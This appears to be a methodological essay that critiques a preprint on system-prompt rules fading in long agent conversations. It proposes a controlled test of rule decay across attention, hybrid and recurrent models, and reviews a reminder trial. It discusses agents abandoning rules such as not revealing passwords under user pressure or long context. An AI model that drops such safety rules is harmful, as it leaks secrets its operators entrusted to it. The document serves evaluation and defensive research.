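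The amount of text Gemma's layers can access does not easily explain its result. According to *Gemma 4* (2026), five of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, so few layers could attend directly to the policy file. The system prompt did not contain the rules, so it would not have helped if the company running the model had reinserted it at each step, as Gamage suggests it might have.

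Even a clear split between the attention and hybrid models would not have settled whether recurrent layers make rules fade, because there are only two models of each kind and they differ in size, training data and instruction training. Qwen3.5 also reasons before answering by default, and Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 for that mode, not 0.

The experiment also has no run without the policy file, so we don't know how often each model would use bullet points without the rule. If Qwen3.5 uses them in 90% of such summaries by default, its 10% compliance at turn 25 means the rule no longer has any effect. If Gemma rarely uses them by default, its perfect score is weak evidence that it was following this rule. Gemma did obey all three requirements in every trial, though, so it was clearly following the file.

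### Which rules the models broke

Gamage's main finding is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. The 73% and 33% figures are for Mistral's compliance with one prohibition, the rule about bullet points. Averaged over all five prohibitions, Mistral's compliance in the plain version fell from 95% to 80% over the same turns, and to 71% by turn 25.

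Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron together broke prohibitions 60 more times at turn 25 than at turn 5. The rule about bullet points accounts for 35 of these additional violations. Mistral's compliance with the rule about code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, which accounts for another 14. Compliance with the remaining prohibitions hardly changed. The models followed "never use markdown headers" in at least 87% of trials, even though a long incident report is a natural place for headers.

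Gamage uses the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test to show that prohibitions fail more often than requirements. The test compares the two failure rates within each combination of depth and version, then combines the comparisons into one statistic, χ². A large χ² means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but it doesn't indicate which rate is higher. Gamage reports significant results "in the predicted direction" for Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron.

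Gamage's own tables contradict this for both hybrids. Nearly every percentage is based on 30 trials, so readers can convert them to counts. The next table adds up the counts across all six depths in the plain version and the version with cloud tools.

| Model | Requirements broken | Prohibitions broken | Reported χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 25 of 1,080 (2%) | 312 of 1,800 (17%) | 147 |
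| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1,089 | 2 of 1,815 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 244 of 1,080 (23%) | 315 of 1,800 (17.5%) | 10.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 182 of 1,080 (17%) | 201 of 1,800 (11%) | 18.6 |

Both hybrids broke requirements more often than prohibitions. Calculating χ² from these totals gives about 146 for Mistral, 11 for Qwen3.5 and 18 for Nemotron, very close to the reported values. The significant results for the hybrids therefore almost certainly reflect real differences in the opposite direction from Gamage's claim. Of the four models, only Mistral's results support the claim.

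The results also don't show that hybrids are worse at following requirements. All 244 of Qwen3.5's requirement violations involved the AUDIT-OK tag, and 291 of its 315 prohibition violations involved bullet points, so for that model the test mostly compares two awkward rules. Eight rules are too few to separate the effect of a rule's type from the peculiarities of each rule.

The test also compares average failure rates, so it doesn't show whether compliance with prohibitions declines faster than compliance with requirements. Gamage tests this with a separate regression. For Mistral, the regression gives much weaker evidence than the main test (p = 0.04, compared with less than 10⁻³³). For Nemotron, the gap shifts against prohibitions as the conversation grows, mainly because the model gets better at following the requirements. In the plain version, Nemotron's average compliance with requirements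 rose from 46% at turn 5 to 96% at turn 25, while its compliance with prohibitions fell from 95% to 91%.

Longer summaries could produce the same pattern without any fading. Suppose that a summary has n lines and that each line has a probability p of being a bullet point. The model then obeys the prohibition with probability

(1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, this is 60% for a summary of 10 lines and 21% for one of 30 lines. By contrast, a single mention of the incident number satisfies the requirement to include it, so a longer summary gives the model more chances to comply. A model has more to report after investigating for 25 turns than after five, and may well write a longer summary. Gamage acknowledges that the analysis does not adjust for answer length.

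Gamage rates the rules about bullet points and the incident number as equally hard, to rule out difficulty as the explanation, but the paper reports no measurements to support these ratings. The rule about bullet points also combines a requirement with a prohibition: "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points". A numbered list with a few dashes under one item follows most of this instruction but still fails the check. A fairer comparison would phrase the same behaviour in two ways, such as "never use bullet points" and "always write in plain paragraphs", and score both with the same program.

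### What adding tools changed

The April 2026 preprint attributes the failures to attention dilution. The cloud tools were meant to test this explanation by adding a lot of text at once. At turn 5, they reduced compliance with the bullet-point rule from 60% to 10% in Qwen3.5, from 77% to 43% in Nemotron, and from 73% to 50% in Mistral. Gemma stayed at 100%.

Compliance fell more in both hybrids than in either attention model, a difference worth testing with matched models. But the fall may be unrelated to distance. Gamage supplied the tool descriptions through a separate field in the request, and chat software commonly places such descriptions at the start of the context. If that happened here, the extra text came before the policy file and lengthened the context without increasing the distance between the rules and the summary, so the fall in compliance would not be fading.

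The padding control suggests that the content of the tool descriptions mattered more than their length. Gamage ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, where the cloud tools raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by 12.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The control's neutral descriptions were slightly longer but reproduced only 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

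Neither of these models is a hybrid, and Gamage did not record which rules they broke. So the padding control can't show, for any architecture, whether extra text weakens prohibitions more than requirements.

Gamage nevertheless calls the number of tokens the main predictor of failure, because it predicted failures in a regression while the number of turns did not. The two findings are compatible because the trials with the cloud tools had far more tokens, averaging 12,623 at turn 5 compared with 2,639 in the plain version. The number of tokens could therefore predict failure simply because it was higher in the trials with cloud tools.

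### The safe turn depth

For operators, Gamage proposes a "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with the bullet-point rule falls to 50%. If compliance is c₁ at turn t₁, just above 50%, and c₂ at the next tested turn t₂, just below it, the estimate is

t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (c₁ − 50%) / (c₁ − c₂)

In the plain version, Qwen3.5's compliance was 60% at turn 5 and 36.7% at turn 10. The formula gives 5 + 5 × 10/23.3, or 7.1 turns, which is the figure Gamage reports. However, the paper defines the measure using the version with cloud tools. In that version, Qwen3.5's compliance was already down to 10% at turn 5, so the formula cannot give 7.1.

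| Model | Reported | Calculated, plain version | Calculated, with cloud tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 7.1 | below 50% at every depth |
| Nemotron 3 Super | more than 25 | 9.0, then back to 50% or more from turn 16 | below 50% at every depth |
| Gemma 4 31B | undefined | never below 50% | never below 50% |

With the cloud tools, Nemotron broke the rule in more than half of the trials at every depth tested. Its erroneous safe depth of "more than 25" turns could mislead an operator into thinking the model is reliable.

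Gamage also recommends converting the safe depth into a token limit, about 15,000 for Mistral, arguing that the real limit is the volume of text. Mistral's results don't support this, because its compliance crossed 50% at the same turn in both versions even though the cloud tools had added about 10,000 tokens. The number of turns, or something that grows with it, fits these results better. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) page now lists the model as deprecated, so operators would need a new estimate for its successor anyway.

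"Safe depth" is a poor name because the model breaks the rule half the time at that depth. An operator protecting passwords would want a much stricter threshold, and estimating one takes many more than 30 trials per depth. Gamage recommends restating the rules before the safe depth and says this restores compliance, but the preprint describes no trials with such reminders.

### Dilution or the model's own example

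Requirements may last through self-reinforcement, which depends little on attention to the policy file. A model that begins every reply with "STATUS:" fills its context with examples of doing so, and can continue by copying its latest reply. A reply that follows a prohibition, such as one against bullet points, leaves a much less distinctive example.

Gamage considers self-reinforcement but favours dilution, arguing that self-reinforcement would have made compliance with requirements high from turn 5, whereas compliance was unstable in Nemotron and, for one rule, in Mistral. But at turn 5 a model has only a few earlier replies to copy. Nemotron's rise from 46% to 96% looks like self-reinforcement building over the conversation, since dilution alone should cause a fall.

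Failure to follow an instruction can sustain itself in the same way. Qwen3.5 added the AUDIT-OK tag in only 23–47% of trials in the plain version, with no clear trend. If it left out the tag early on, those replies became examples of leaving it out. Both AUDIT-OK and "STATUS:" are ordinary text in the reply, although Gamage suggests that AUDIT-OK differs because it leaves no visible trace.

Compliance with prohibitions could also decline because one violation leads to others, as in VerIFY. Gamage acknowledges this possibility and leaves it to future work to test it with conversations in which every earlier reply obeys the rules. Comparing the plain version with the cloud-tools version does not rule it out, because the model writes its own replies in both.

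The abstract of *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a different explanation from the preprint. It attributes the survival of requirements to self-reinforcement, an explanation the preprint had left open. It also says that token volume alone does not drive the effect, yet still attributes the failure of prohibitions to competition with a "growing context volume". The number of trials and the main figures are the same as in the preprint, so the new explanation does not seem to come from a new experiment.

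*IHDec* (2026) tested the influence of earlier replies directly by editing them. In conversations where users make requests that conflict with the system prompt, it replaced the model's earlier replies with either a neutral sentence or answers to a version of the request that had no conflict. Models then kept to the system prompt better as the conversation went on. This supports self-reinforcement, although the edits also removed evidence that the model had given in to the user before.

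Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the content or the length of a model's earlier replies affected its later performance. Five models solved tasks whose details arrived over several messages. These tasks measured problem-solving, not obedience. The team then reran each conversation with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". In 264 conversations, this raised scores by an average of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the length of the original reply raised them by 0.068, so length made almost no difference and the gain came from removing what the model had written. Across all 2,973 conversations, the gain was only 0.027.

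The effect could be larger for a rule about formatting. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that quirks of style, as well as errors, spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones in real conversations, and using bullet points is a habit of this kind.

Gamage's results also can't show whether a model that used bullet points had lost the rule from memory, because the question after the summary is about timestamps in the logs, not the policy.

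### Instructions opposed by a pattern

If self-reinforcement protects requirements, they should fail quickly when earlier replies violate them. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested this on 13 models, none of them a known hybrid. The user's first message gives an instruction, such as to always answer "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 replies that do something else, such as answering "EU", and ask one more question.

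When the instruction was to repeat a fixed word or phrase, only six of the 13 models still obeyed it more than half the time after three contrary replies. The conversation was still very short, so distance cannot explain these failures. With 50 contrary replies, the instruction is further away and the pattern of contrary replies is stronger, so fading may contribute, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. The results do show that models do not reliably keep following an instruction just because it is a requirement.

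Averaged over all the lengths tested, compliance with these fixed phrases ranged from 1% for Qwen3-235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, both of which are attention models. Differences in training can therefore produce almost the full range of results within one architecture, which is another reason to draw only tentative conclusions from four unmatched models.

Models resisted the pattern longer when the task required varied answers, such as translating each question into Russian. A follow-up on three models suggests that the variety itself helps. When models had to label each question "science" or "humanities", they had to read it but gave one-word answers, and they followed the pattern about as easily as when they replied with fixed phrases. They resisted better when they had to write varied sentences on a set topic, even though those sentences ignored the question. If identical replies are the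 easiest to copy, fixed strings such as "STATUS:" and INC-08453 should be unusually self-reinforcing. Gamage's requirements may therefore last longer than a requirement such as "always explain the risks".

Reasoning before answering also raised average compliance with fixed phrases from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4 70B, although the model sometimes reasoned correctly and then followed the pattern anyway. A comparison of architectures should therefore use the same reasoning setting for every model.

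### From bullet points to passwords

Gamage chose formatting rules because safety training does not reinforce them and a program can check them reliably. Gamage argues that the rule "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on disclosing secrets, but also says nobody has tested whether the two fade at the same rate.

Camassa and Shiller found that models followed instructions for longer when these agreed with their trained values. On average, models obeyed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and an instruction to say "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. When instructions to make true or false statements about the shape of the earth were also included, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% for the instructions that agreed with its training and 6% for those that did not. This may be why the security rules in VerIFY held up better than the style rules, since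 training probably supports a rule to protect passwords more than a ban on bullet points.

A safety prohibition can also affect what appears in the conversation, because the model may have to refuse a request. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how refusals carry over from one question to the next in three open-weight models. On one set of potentially harmful questions, the models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous question, and 33% of the time if they had not. But the researchers had put similar questions next to each other, so neighbouring questions might have received the same response even if the conversation had no influence. The carry-over weakened when they shuffled the topics, which fits either explanation.

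If refusals do reinforce themselves, an agent that users regularly ask for passwords could follow its rule against revealing them for longer than an agent that only reads logs. The second agent may process 100,000 tokens without having to refuse anything. When someone then asks for a password, it has no earlier refusal to copy and must rely on whatever remains of the original instruction.

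## Designing a test that separates fading from other failures

To show that distance weakened the agent's rule, a tester has to change the distance and nothing else. A single long conversation cannot do this, so the test needs many separate runs that differ in one respect at a time:

1. Choose models that differ as little as possible except in architecture.
2. Write rules that these models break when nobody gives them the rule.
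3. Place each rule at several distances from the request, including one beyond the training length.
4. Run controls for everything else that changes with length.
5. Measure the rule's effect on the probability of an obedient answer, and count obedient answers too.
6. Fit curves to the results and match the overall pattern to a cause.
7. Set a reminder interval and test it.

### Matched models

The most closely matched sets consist of base models, which continue text but have not learned to follow instructions. Mamba-2.8b and the attention model Pythia-2.8b were both trained on the Pile, a public dataset. Mamba's developers also offer a Mamba-2 model, a Transformer and a hybrid, each with about 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. InfoQ (2025) quotes a similar comparison by NVIDIA at 8 billion parameters. But a base model may ignore a system prompt however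 recently it appeared, so the tester would first have to give every model in the set the same instruction training.

Some instruction-tuned pairs of hybrid and attention models now exist. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid to compare with the attention model Olmo 3 7B. IBM's *granite-4.0-h-micro* page lists a 3-billion-parameter hybrid alongside an attention model of the same size, and The Decoder reports that all Granite 4.0 models had the same training data. IBM's *Granite 4.0 Nano* (2025) adds smaller pairs, with about 1 billion and 350 million parameters.

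Other teams take a trained attention model, replace some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones, and retrain it briefly. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) made hybrids from Qwen3 this way. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) made purely recurrent models from Qwen2.5, and *Llamba* (2025) did the same with Llama 3. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) made a series of models in which 50%, 25%, 12.5% or none of the layers use attention.

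| Attention model | Counterpart | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B: 3 recurrent layers for each attention layer | Long-context training, some fine-tuning data |
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | Granite 4.0 H-Micro: 36 recurrent layers, 4 attention | How the model encodes position |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B, retrained the same way | Hybrids with half recurrent layers | Conversion |
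| Qwen2.5 7B, 32B and 72B | QRWKV: all recurrent | Conversion, on texts of at most 16,384 tokens |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Four versions with 50% to 0% attention | Conversion |

The Olmo and Granite pairs test different architectural changes. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers attend only to a recent window of text. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with recurrent ones and keeps the full-attention layers. If Olmo Hybrid follows a rule for longer than Olmo 3, its recurrent memory has probably helped. Granite H-Micro has four attention layers where Micro has 40, so comparing them shows the effect of removing most of a model's attention layers.

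In each pair, the two models follow instructions about equally well on short prompts. On the IFEval benchmark, Olmo 3 scores 82.0 and Olmo Hybrid 80.5 after the same stage of fine-tuning on preferred answers, while Granite Micro scores 82.3 and H-Micro 84.3. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered how switching to a hybrid affects safety.

Models that score about the same on short prompts can perform very differently on long ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built two hybrids from Qwen3-8B by replacing half of its attention layers. In one they replaced the layers that mattered least for long contexts, and in the other they replaced evenly spaced layers. The hybrids scored 74.9 and 75.2, respectively, for instruction following on short prompts. On long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens, the first reached 82% of the Transformer's score and the second reached 52%.

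Purely recurrent models are the hardest to match. Merrill and colleagues found that the recurrent Falcon Mamba scored 68% on the long-context benchmark RULER at 4,000 tokens, 24% at 16,000 and 0% at 64,000. With a score of 0%, a test at 64,000 tokens can't show whether a rule has faded. If a converted model such as QRWKV loses a rule at 32,000 tokens, the reason may be its brief training on shorter texts rather than fading.

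None of these sets includes all three types of model (attention, hybrid and purely recurrent) trained from scratch on the same data and then tuned to follow instructions. The tester can instead compare each recurrent or hybrid model with its attention counterpart. The Llama 3 series allows a further check, because any fading that recurrence causes should increase as the share of attention falls. However, Goldstein and colleagues note that this conversion method performs poorly when it removes all the attention.

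### Rules and requests

The rules should be stricter than the model's default behaviour. To check this, the tester makes each request without the rule and keeps those where the model usually does what the rule would forbid. Canaverde and colleagues set the threshold at 70%. Four rules are enough for a first test:

| Behaviour | Prohibition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Never show a password | Always replace passwords with "[hidden]" |
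| Server names | Never show a server's name | Always replace server names with "[server]" |

The two rules in each row concern the same behaviour, unlike those in Gamage's experiment, so one program can score both by searching the reply for the password or the server's name. The test includes the server rules because safety training probably does little to support them. If the password rules last much longer than the server rules, safety training may explain the difference.

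A requirement that applies at the end of an answer would bias the comparison with prohibitions. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models had to follow a formatting rule while doing another task. Compliance with a rule about how the answer should end fell by 50% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17% in two other models, while compliance with a ban on certain words did not fall in any of them. The competing task, not distance, made these requirements fail more often than prohibitions.

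The log lines that contain the password should come immediately before the request. If they come earlier, a recurrent model that has lost the password from its state will appear to be following the instruction not to reveal it.

Each run should contain the same number of rules, preferably one. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules that each replaced one word with another in meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules. If errors are independent and each of 38 rules applies once, 14% of answers will have no errors. An agent picks up user preferences and tool instructions as it works, so by 100,000 tokens it may break a rule because it has too many to follow. To measure this effect separately, the tester can add 10, 20 or 40 harmless rules at the shortest distance.

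A program should do the scoring wherever possible. Kutomanov cites a study in which 66% of answers followed all ten of their instructions according to a judge model, but only 21% did according to a program.

### Distances

The distances should grow by a constant factor, for example 125, 500, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Equal steps of 25,000 would miss changes within the first few thousand tokens. The longest distance should exceed the length of the model's training texts, because recurrent models can fail abruptly beyond that length. Granite's sequence length is 128,000 tokens, so testing Granite requires a seventh distance, such as 512,000.

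The tester should count distance in each model's own tokens, since models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The tester should also keep the prompt's layout the same. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested question answering about a long document in four formats. For the model Sonnet 5, the spread in accuracy between formats rose from 11.7 percentage points at 256,000 tokens to 20.0 at 512,000.

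### Controls

| Control | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| The same text without the rule | A change in the model's default behaviour |
| The rule just before the request, after the same filler | A general decline in long contexts |
| Neutral filler and real logs of equal length | An effect of the content, not the length |
| Earlier replies that the tester has fixed in advance | Imitation of the model's own lapses |
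| A separate question asking what the rule was | Complete loss of the rule, if the answer is right |
| A rerun that stores the recurrent state in 32-bit precision | Accumulated rounding errors |

In the no-rule control, the tester should replace the rule with a neutral sentence of the same length, so that everything after it keeps its position. Leaving the system prompt empty can introduce a mild safety instruction into the control. When Granite receives no system prompt, for example, its chat template inserts one that asks for "professional, accurate, and safe" responses.

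Some chat formats allow a system message only at the start, so a rule placed at the end has to go in a user message, which the model may treat as less authoritative. To keep the comparison fair, the tester can put the rule in a user message at both the start and the end, and run the system-prompt version separately.

A tester can write the model's earlier replies in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) placed 100 medical exchanges before each test question, with the answers presented as the model's own. Depending on the condition, none, 75%, 90% or all of the answers were harmful. The same method can produce a history of obedient replies. But the VerIFY experiment showed that some models follow a pattern of obedient replies even if they never received the instruction, so the control without the instruction needs the same history. *Same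 Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) avoids giving examples by replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, while keeping every user message.

Asking the model to state the rule would remind it of the rule, so the question should go to a separate copy of the model's memory. The output limit should also be high enough for the model to finish its answer. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Gemini Pro seemed to recall its instructions only 81% of the time, but a limit on output length had cut off most of its final answers. With a higher limit, its recall was 100%.

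A model that correctly recalls a rule may not be using it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested separately whether models could retrieve distant context and whether they used it to interpret a later text. At 128,000 tokens, one Qwen model scored 100% on retrieval and 92% on interpretation. Its interpretation score at 64,000 tokens was 90%, so the score did not fall at the longer distance.

**Precision.** A recurrent layer updates its state at every token, so small rounding errors can build up over a long context and look like fading. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they switched off a common software optimisation. They got similar scores with the optimisation on when they stored the recurrent state in 32-bit precision.

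Some studies also exclude trials in which the model never followed the rule. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), for example, told coding models to store money as whole numbers of cents and counted only the trials that began correctly. This separates a lost rule from one the model never followed, but it can make compliance appear to fade when it doesn't. If a model obeys at random 80% of the time at every distance, compliance among the trials that began correctly will seem to fall from 100% to 80%. The tester should therefore keep all the trials and compare compliance rates at different distances.

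### A graded measure of the rule's effect

A rule can lose much of its strength before the model's answers change. To detect this, the tester writes an obedient answer in advance and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The rule's effect at distance d is

E(d) = log P(answer | rule, filler, request) − log P(answer | no rule, same filler, request)

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same measure, but compares one rule with another rather than with no rule. Both runs score the same answer word by word, so a difference at one word cannot come from differences earlier in the answer.

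Suppose that an obedient answer and a disobedient one differ at a single token, where the model writes either "[hidden]" or the password:

| Distance | P(obedient) with rule | P(obedient) without | E | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 95% | 10% | 2.25 | 5.14 |
| 32,000 | 60% | 12% | 1.61 | 2.40 |

Measured by E, 71% of the rule's effect remains at 32,000 tokens. But with a default of 10%, E cannot exceed 2.30, because no probability can exceed 100%. E therefore barely changes when a strong rule starts to weaken. The last column uses log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which have no ceiling, and by that measure only 47% remains. The tester should report both measures.

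Log-odds also help separate fading from pressure. Suppose a rule adds 5 to the log-odds of obedience at every distance. After dull logs, the log-odds without the rule are −2, so with the rule they are 3 and the agent obeys 95% of the time. After a user has demanded the password for an hour, the log-odds without the rule are −7. With the rule they are −2, so the agent obeys only 12% of the time and usually leaks the password, even though the rule's effect has not faded.

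This measure covers only answers that the tester thought of, so the models also have to write their own answers. A reasoning model's probability of giving an answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the tester can measure log-probabilities with reasoning switched off and count the answers that obey the instruction with it switched on.

### How many tests are enough

Three architectures, six distances, four rules, three placements (rule first, rule last and no rule) and 200 requests make 43,200 responses. The 200 comes from a standard formula for the number of requests needed to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂:

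n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 196. With only 30 requests, as in Gamage's experiment, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 67%. With 200 requests, the range is about 43% to 57%.

Comparing architectures takes more requests. The tester needs about 340 per cell to show that a recurrent model falls from 90% to 80% while an attention model stays at 90%, because both rates for each model are uncertain. Combining the four rules gives 800 per cell, but that makes sense only if the rules behave alike.

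The requests also need different fillers. If 200 requests share ten log files, a file that confuses the model affects 20 results. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same file, the 200 requests carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. Kutomanov cites a case in which accounting for such groups tripled the standard errors.

If the model rereads everything for each response, the test takes about 1.2 billion tokens, three quarters of them at the longest distance. Saving copies of the model's memory cuts this to about 0.5 billion, because the model then reads each filler only five times, once without a rule and once after each of the four rules. For the rule-last condition, the tester can add the rule and the request to a copy of the no-rule memory.

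The real logs, fixed histories and 32-bit reruns require additional runs. The tester can limit the number by using only two distances, one short and one where obedience has clearly fallen.

### Telling the curves apart

To find the shape of the decline, the tester should fit three curves to the rule's effect in log-odds: an exponential, a power law and a step from one level to another. One way to compare them is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. When the standard error of each point is known, it is

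AIC = sum of [(observed − predicted) / standard error]² + 2 × number of fitted parameters

Here is an invented result with a standard error of 5 percentage points, together with curves fitted to it:

| Distance | Observed effect | Exponential, half-life 20,000 | Power law, exponent 0.17 | Step after 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 100% | 100% | 114% | 91% |
| 500 | 97% | 99% | 90% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 94% | 71% | 91% |
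| 8,000 | 78% | 76% | 56% | 91% |
| 32,000 | 35% | 33% | 44% | 19% |
| 128,000 | 3% | 1% | 35% | 19% |
| **AIC** | | **5** | **92** | **38** |

A lower score is better, and a gap of more than about 10 is usually decisive, so the exponential is clearly the better fit. Real results may be less clear, especially between an exponential and a step, because both can keep most of the effect at 8,000 tokens and lose most of it by 32,000. The tester should then add distances of 12,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens.

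Averages can hide sudden failures, so the tester should also follow each request across all the distances. If the instruction has either its full effect or almost none on most requests, the loss is sudden.

### From results to causes

| Result at long distance | Most likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's effect is near zero, the model can't complete the rule from its opening words, and a decoder finds no trace | The rule is gone from memory | Restating the rule more often |
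| The effect on ordinary answers is near zero, but the model can state the rule | The model does not use the rule when answering | A reminder next to the request |
| The effect is still large, but the model gives in after pressure and not after dull text of the same length | Other text outweighs the rule | Training on priorities, an external filter |
| The model breaks the rule even when it comes last | General decline in long contexts | Shorter contexts |
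| Obedience falls only when the model writes its own history | Imitation of its own lapses | Removing the lapses from the context |
| Obedience falls equally with and without the rule | Changed default behaviour | A stronger rule or a filter |

Only the first two rows describe fading. If the model already breaks the rule at 125 tokens, distance is not the main problem, and the tester should first try clearer wording or fewer rules. Several causes can also act together. For example, if a rule's effect has weakened but not vanished, the model may still follow it after dull logs but break it under mild pressure.

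### Recovery after a reset

Removing the suspect text is another way to find out whether it caused the failure. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) asked seven attention models multiple-choice questions after a user had repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, then compared several ways of undoing the pressure. A model had fully recovered if its answer probabilities returned almost exactly to those in a clean conversation.

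| Attempted repair | Recovered, out of 14 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| User withdraws the claim, a system message says to ignore it, or the model checks itself | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the facts of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Software removes the conversation | 14 |

The pressure therefore continued to influence the model even after the user had admitted the mistake. The test used factual questions and had no standing rule to obey, but its method can be adapted to the agent. The tester should replace the user's demands with neutral text of the same length, because deleting them would also bring the rule closer to the request. If the agent then obeys the rule, the demands had overridden it; otherwise, the distance between the rule and the request is the more likely cause.

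Resetting a recurrent model is harder because deleting messages from the transcript doesn't remove their effect on the model's state. The software has to rebuild the state or restore an earlier copy. An operator can save the state immediately after the system prompt and restore it whenever the agent starts a new task.

### Reminders as a diagnosis

A reminder that restores obedience does not prove that the rule had faded. In an example from Dongre and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit in turns 2 and 3, then obeyed again after a reminder at turn 4. The original instruction was only a few turns old, and the user had kept making requests that conflicted with it.

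The test can also compare three reminders. The first restates the rule in full, the second only points to it (for example, "Follow the security rules in your system prompt"), and the third is an unrelated sentence of the same length. If the pointer works as well as the full rule, the rule was still in memory and the model had not been using it. If only the full rule works, the rule was probably lost or too weak to retrieve. The unrelated sentence shows whether any interruption has the same effect. The pointer must not mention passwords, or the model could guess the rule from it.

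### The September 2026 trial of reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested five kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, and after every fourth turn, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. The judges did not see the instructions.

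Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. In others, software added one whenever the score moved too far from its starting level. Each reminder was either the whole persona or an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt. In the fifth condition, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the starting level and wrote a short correction, such as an instruction to show more of a particular symptom.

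| Condition | Cut in the later rate of decline | Median change in score over the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | – | −21.0 |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 35% | −13.2 |
| Full persona, when needed | 38% | −12.9 |
| Pointer to the persona, fixed schedule | 22% | −15.5 |
| Pointer to the persona, when needed | 27% | −15.2 |
| Correction of specific behaviour, when needed | 87% | −6.9 |

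Every kind of reminder reduced the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages in the middle column cover only the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work, and much of the decline had already happened by then. Over the whole conversation, the specific corrections reduced the median decline by 67%, from 21.0 points to 6.9, and full restatement reduced it by 37–39%.

The pointers contained nothing about the persona, so their success suggests that the models could still retrieve some of the persona from the original prompt. Restating the persona in full worked only slightly better. At least part of the drift in these short conversations was therefore a failure to use the instructions.

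Besides their wording, the specific corrections had the advantage of including how the model's behaviour differed from the measured target. The trial did not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of this information. For a password rule, such a correction would come too late, since the monitor can describe a leak only after it has happened. These corrections suit rules that an agent can break once without much harm, such as those on format or tone.

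Monitoring for drift and adding reminders only when it appeared worked no better overall than adding them on a fixed schedule. It also did not reduce the number of reminders, because the tested thresholds triggered them at least as often as the schedule did.

### Setting and checking the interval

The effect of each reminder in the trial was brief. When reminders repeated the full persona on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 points across intervals without one, though the second figure includes the early decline before any reminders. Each reminder disappeared from the context after one reply. Using five reminders instead of three slowed the overall decline only slightly.

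Reminders may last longer if the operator leaves them in the context. To decide how often to repeat them, the tester uses real logs as filler and finds the longest distance at which the agent still obeys often enough, judged by the lower end of the confidence interval. If that distance is 16,000 tokens, a reminder every 8,000 tokens leaves a margin for texts harder than those in the test. Over 100,000 tokens, the agent would need 12 reminders, which at 50 tokens each add only 0.6% to the text.

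The software should count tokens, not turns, because a single command can return 50,000 tokens of logs. If a result is longer than the interval, the reminder should come between that result and the agent's next reply.

The tester then has to check the reminder schedule in full-length runs. Tests are most informative just before a reminder is due, when the rule is furthest back in the context. Tests right after a reminder will nearly always pass. The checks should also continue to the end of the run, since later reminders may work less well than the first. If 300 independent tests at the weakest point produce no leaks, the true leak rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 leak-free tests.

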